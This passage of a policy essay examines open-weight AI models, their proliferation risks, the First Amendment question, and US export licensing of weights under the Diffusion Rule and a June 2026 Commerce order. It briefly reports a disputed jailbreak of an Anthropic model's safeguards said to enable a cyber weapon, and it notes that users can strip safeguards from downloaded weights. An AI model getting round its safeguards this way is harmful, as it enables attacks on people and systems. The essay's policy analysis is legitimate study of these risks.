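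Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The UK's AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models trailed it by four to seven months, they would reach that ability between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat such a jump. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly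 assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models.

Chinese developers may stop releasing the weights of their best models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that Beijing is serious about both and has not decided how to balance them. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release (CNAS 2026).

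In October Beijing announced draft export controls. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights and considers what it means for countries that want AI they control themselves. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Beijing could cut off only future models, because, like Meta, it cannot recall weights once they are published.

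### Is publication a form of proliferation?

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) treat DeepSeek's open models as a proliferation problem. A terrorist could run such a model on local hardware, where nobody could detect the misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what the model was for. They conclude that controls based on nuclear inspections are no longer enough. They propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, with credits for developers who help prevent proliferation. They admit that these risks may be impossible to quantify, which would make the tax hard to set.

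Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about open models in biology, because an attacker might make a pandemic virus quickly while defenders would need years to produce and distribute a vaccine. The outlook is better for software because a company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, though many users are slow to install it.

Supporters of openness argue that it also helps defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open weights with open-source software, which anyone can study and improve and which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weaker for safeguards, because a user who downloads a model can remove them. Still, some safety research requires the weights, including part of UK AISI's. Anthropic and Microsoft both have a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells access to closed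 models and Microsoft rents out servers on which customers run open ones.

The case from competition and independence is stronger. Open models let smaller companies and universities work with AI they could never afford to train, and hospitals can use them without sending patient data to anyone. A supplier can't alter or withdraw a model that the customer holds, whereas Anthropic disabled two of its closed models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export order (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically only exchange one dependency for another. They would depend on China for updates, but they could keep running the models they already had.

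Some advocates of openness also doubt that restrictions would control much. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. This objection is persuasive when equally good models are already public, but weak against withholding the first model to reach a dangerous level, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

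Amodei himself calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so the practical dispute is about when a model becomes dangerous and who tests for it. "Proliferation" is a fair word for publishing a model that would let a small group make a pathogen, but it is misleading for most of the models that people download.

### Tiers, safe harbours and bans

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer widens access to a model only as evidence of its safety builds up. The developer might first offer access over the internet, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them. Each stage gives testers time to find problems. The LLaMA leak shows the risk of the middle stage, since the weights can leak from any researcher who has a full copy. It would be safer to let researchers examine the model on the developer's machines.

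A safe harbour would protect developers from liability if they followed set precautions. For example, a developer could repeat OpenAI's worst-case test and not be liable for later misuse if the model stayed below an agreed limit. This would help small developers, who can't monitor their users and could not survive a large lawsuit. But attackers' methods improve after release, so a model that passed the test honestly could become dangerous later, when nobody would be liable and the model could not be recalled.

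Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that this would work only if China took part, and thinks China might, because biological attacks threaten it too. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei opposes such a ban because it would apply to legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to be terrorists.

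Supporters of banning dangerous models reply that a ban need not be perfect. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This is most true of large models. A two-terabyte model needs at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, but it fits on four if users round each weight from two bytes to half a byte.

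Enforcing a ban on a released model would mean removing its files from websites, and other countries would have to act against their own hosting sites. Cloud companies would have to recognise the model on their customers' machines, even after fine-tuning had changed the weights so that they no longer matched a list of known files. A group that bought its own chips could still run a copy it had downloaded earlier. A ban could keep a dangerous model out of ordinary commerce and deter casual misuse, but it would be least effective against the determined groups that cause most concern.

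### Free speech and the H-bomb article

An American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, sued over export rules that required him to get permission before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that source code, the form in which programmers write software, can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other courts adopted its reasoning. In 2001 one of them agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did.

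Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because even an expert can't read billions of numbers and learn what they mean, and because weights are mainly used to instruct a machine. He allows exceptions, such as publishing weights as a political protest. Lawfare, which published his article, has also published the opposing view that rules on language models should have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

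Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These could include clear standards, quick decisions, court review and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. That seems prudent. Rozenshtein's argument covers only the weights, and a law that also stopped researchers from publishing papers or training code would be much harder to defend.

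The closest nuclear precedent dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government argued that Morland had combined public facts in a way that revealed something new, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication.

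Zhang and Henderson suggest in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act's “born secret” doctrine might apply to open weights if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. The government could then have grounds to block the weights' release. With a closed model, the doctrine might cover only the answers, because the developer can filter them. The Act covers only nuclear information, so Congress would need to pass a new law to treat knowledge of pathogens or hacking the same way.

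The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published Morland's article that November. A court order barring one American developer from releasing its weights would likewise become pointless if a rival released a comparable model, and the court could not stop a rival in China from doing so.

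## Licensing the export of weights

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, usually with conditions. Nuclear suppliers have coordinated their conditions since the 1970s. The United States wrote a licensing rule for weights in January 2025 but stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used a different export power to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

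### Conditions of supply in the nuclear trade

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters began coordinating their controls the next year through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The group's guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government puts them into national law and makes its own licensing decisions.

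The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the technology for them. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set the conditions for supplying a state that has no nuclear weapons. The state must promise not to use the item in any nuclear explosive. It must also accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme, including material it got elsewhere, and agree levels of physical protection with the supplier. If it later passes the item on, the new recipient must make the same promises. For plutonium, highly enriched uranium and enrichment equipment, the original supplier must also consent to the transfer.

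If safeguards on a nuclear export break down and the buyer refuses other checks, the supplier can ask for its items back. That remedy would not work for weights, because the buyer could keep a copy.

The guidelines are strictest about enrichment. Suppliers should try to provide proven enrichment equipment only under conditions that prevent the buyer from copying it, and should withhold design and manufacturing knowledge as far as they can. Selling access to a closed model over the internet is similar, since the customer can use the model without getting the means to build or copy it.

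Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group also tell each other when they refuse to export dual-use items, so that a buyer can't hide a refusal from other suppliers. Nothing comparable exists for weights. China belongs to the nuclear group, but in AI it is the main target of American controls and home to the chief rival suppliers.

### The Diffusion Rule's line at 10^26 operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Most of the framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, deals with chips. It also added an entry to the American export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied.

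The Bureau chose training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Developers fix a compute budget before training, so they know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. The Bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

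The rule includes a method for counting operations. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a simple network this gives

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, so that model would need a licence.

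Nobody can reliably read the number of training operations off a weights file, so the control would depend heavily on developers' own records.

### How open models move the line

The rule exempts published weights entirely. The Bureau knew of no open model above the threshold in January 2025 and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

Published models also determine which closed ones need a licence. A closed model is exempt if its training used fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model using the best published methods. The reasoning is that nobody would bother to steal weights when better ones are free. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would rise to that number. A Chinese laboratory could therefore exempt closed American models by publishing a more capable one.

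A weakness of this adjustment is that it counts operations but doesn't account for how efficiently a developer uses them. Suppose the threshold is 3 × 10^26 operations and an American company has secret methods twice as efficient as the published ones. With 2 × 10^26 operations, it could train a model that would take 4 × 10^26 with published methods. The model would be better than every open one, yet the company could still export its weights without a licence.

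Companies can also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. The new weights stay exempt unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher. (The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry is the binding text.)

### Following one model abroad

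The rule sorts the world into three groups. The first consists of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there can receive controlled weights without a licence if they store them securely. The last group is Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries fall in between. They can buy a limited quantity of advanced chips, but for weights their companies face the same presumption of denial as Chinese ones, which means that officials refuse licences by default.

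The trillion-weight model would have fared as follows.

| Recipient | While the model is closed | Once it is published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese company, storing the weights in Japan | No licence if storage is secure | No licence |
| Japanese company, storing them in Brazil | No licence if storage is secure | No licence |
| Brazilian company | Licence required, presumption of denial | No licence |
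| Chinese company, in any country | Licence required, presumption of denial | No licence |

People in all these countries could have used the closed model over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on that.

The storage conditions resemble the physical protection that nuclear suppliers demand. Weights must be stored on machines that hold no other organisation's data, in a data centre with no windows in the server area. An outside assessor must certify the site each year. The operator must vet staff and exclude anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

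The operator must also limit how fast data can leave through every connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to let a thief extract the weights within six months has to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For the trillion-weight model, a two-terabyte file, this would cover any connection of about 1 megabit per second or faster. A developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no export licence, so these conditions did not bind it.

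The rule also covers weights made abroad with chips under American export control. A French developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Paris would need the US government's permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Nuclear suppliers likewise attach conditions to items that a buyer produces with the equipment they sold. But the nuclear buyer's government accepts those conditions as part of the deal, whereas the French developer would be subject to an American regulation that its government had not agreed to.

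### Is the rule still law?

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under Donald Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

Sources disagree on whether Commerce then rescinded the rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both describe it as rescinded. The best evidence against them is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May 2026 decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Commerce had issued two versions of its announcement, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". It told GAO that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the federal code until the process was finished.

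GAO concluded that the rule therefore remained legally in effect. It also found that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before applying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has listed a rescission on its regulatory agenda, but the listing does not repeal the rule.

As of May 2026, the United States had a licensing requirement for weights that it had chosen not to apply. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to act on a violation, so a later administration could act on an export made now, although the company could argue that it had relied on the announcement.

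### The June 2026 order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest and most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access them inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

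Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made a cyber weapon workable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and other public models could find them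 too.

Anthropic later restored part of the access, and Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

The episode supports the case for closed models, since Anthropic could stop all use within hours. A nuclear supplier can cancel the next shipment of fuel but can't disable the fuel it has already delivered. The episode is also a poor example of licensing. A country that wants to buy a reactor can read the conditions of supply years in advance and work to meet them, whereas Anthropic got a confidential letter on a Friday evening. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

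The legal grounds were also odd. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the ban covered citizens of every foreign country. The Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

### Does using a hosted model export it?

Under the American deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of controlled weights would almost certainly count as such an export. The Diffusion Rule largely avoided this problem by exempting regular employees of companies based in the United States and its 18 partners, but the June letter had no such exemption. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff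 could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

It is much less clear that an ordinary user receives the technology. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2016 the Bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

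The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, selling them looks like a slow way of exporting it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a hosted model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code, so the possibility of extraction alone has not been enough to make something a release.

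Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. Controlled "technology" includes information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore be an export, even if the model itself stayed in the country. This could justify controls on particular answers, but the June letter restricted two whole models. A company that sued over the order on 23 June argued that Commerce had read the law too broadly.

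Under current law, critics of treating remote access as an export have the better case. A power station that sells electricity across a border does not export its uranium, and a company that hosts a model for foreign users does not normally export its weights. The comparison fails for distillation, because a model's outputs can be used to train a similar model, while electricity cannot be turned into uranium. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to consider new legislation, but a weak one for reading remote access into the existing rules.

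Even strict enforcement of the Diffusion Rule would not have supported the order, because the rule's entry for weights covers the files themselves and the Bureau chose not to regulate internet access.

### What a licence can't catch

A licensing rule can't stop a country from training its own models. The Diffusion Rule covers foreign weights only if they were trained on chips subject to American jurisdiction. American law might apply if a Chinese company used smuggled Nvidia chips, but Commerce would find it very hard to prove the chips were used or to stop the weights from being transferred.

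Improving methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.4 × 10^25 by December 2026. A developer could then match a model that had needed a licence while staying far below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then require licences for many more ordinary models, including some no better than those already available abroad.

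Export licensing deliberately exempts published weights. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, as UK AISI estimated, a licence for a closed model would protect a lead of less than a year. Nuclear suppliers get far longer protection from withholding an enrichment plant.

Distillation is harder to control because the weights never move. In September 2026 US agencies warned about six Chinese firms over the practice. The Diffusion Rule had already addressed it in a technical note on counting operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training uses unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer must also count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model is closed, the developer must count the operations used to train it too.

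Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations training a new model, mostly on answers from the closed trillion-weight model. Its own training is well below the threshold, but adding the older model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations brings the total to at least 1.4 × 10^26, so the new weights need a licence. This rule works for a company that American law can reach, but a Chinese firm that distilled an American model on its own chips could ignore it. If the firm published the new weights, they would be exempt anyway, and they might raise the threshold for American closed models.

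The developer is better placed than a licensing office to stop distillation. It can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns of questions and close accounts. Requiring a licence for the weights does not help stop distillation, and a ban on all foreign access shuts out legitimate customers along with the distillers.

Export controls are most useful where a developer openly sends closed weights to a data centre abroad. American companies may need to store copies overseas to give foreign customers fast service, and a licence lets the government insist on good security before a copy leaves. This requirement is the closest counterpart to the conditions of supply for nuclear exports, and it doesn't depend on rival suppliers doing the same, because the developer also wants to protect its weights from theft.

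Controlling releases is separate from controlling exports. A current Senate proposal would let the government block releases. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei had called for the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Such a power could stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, as the Diffusion Rule expressly allows, and it would apply while the developer still held every copy. It could not bind a developer in China. Without clear standards for what counts as dangerous, it could also expose companies to sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June.
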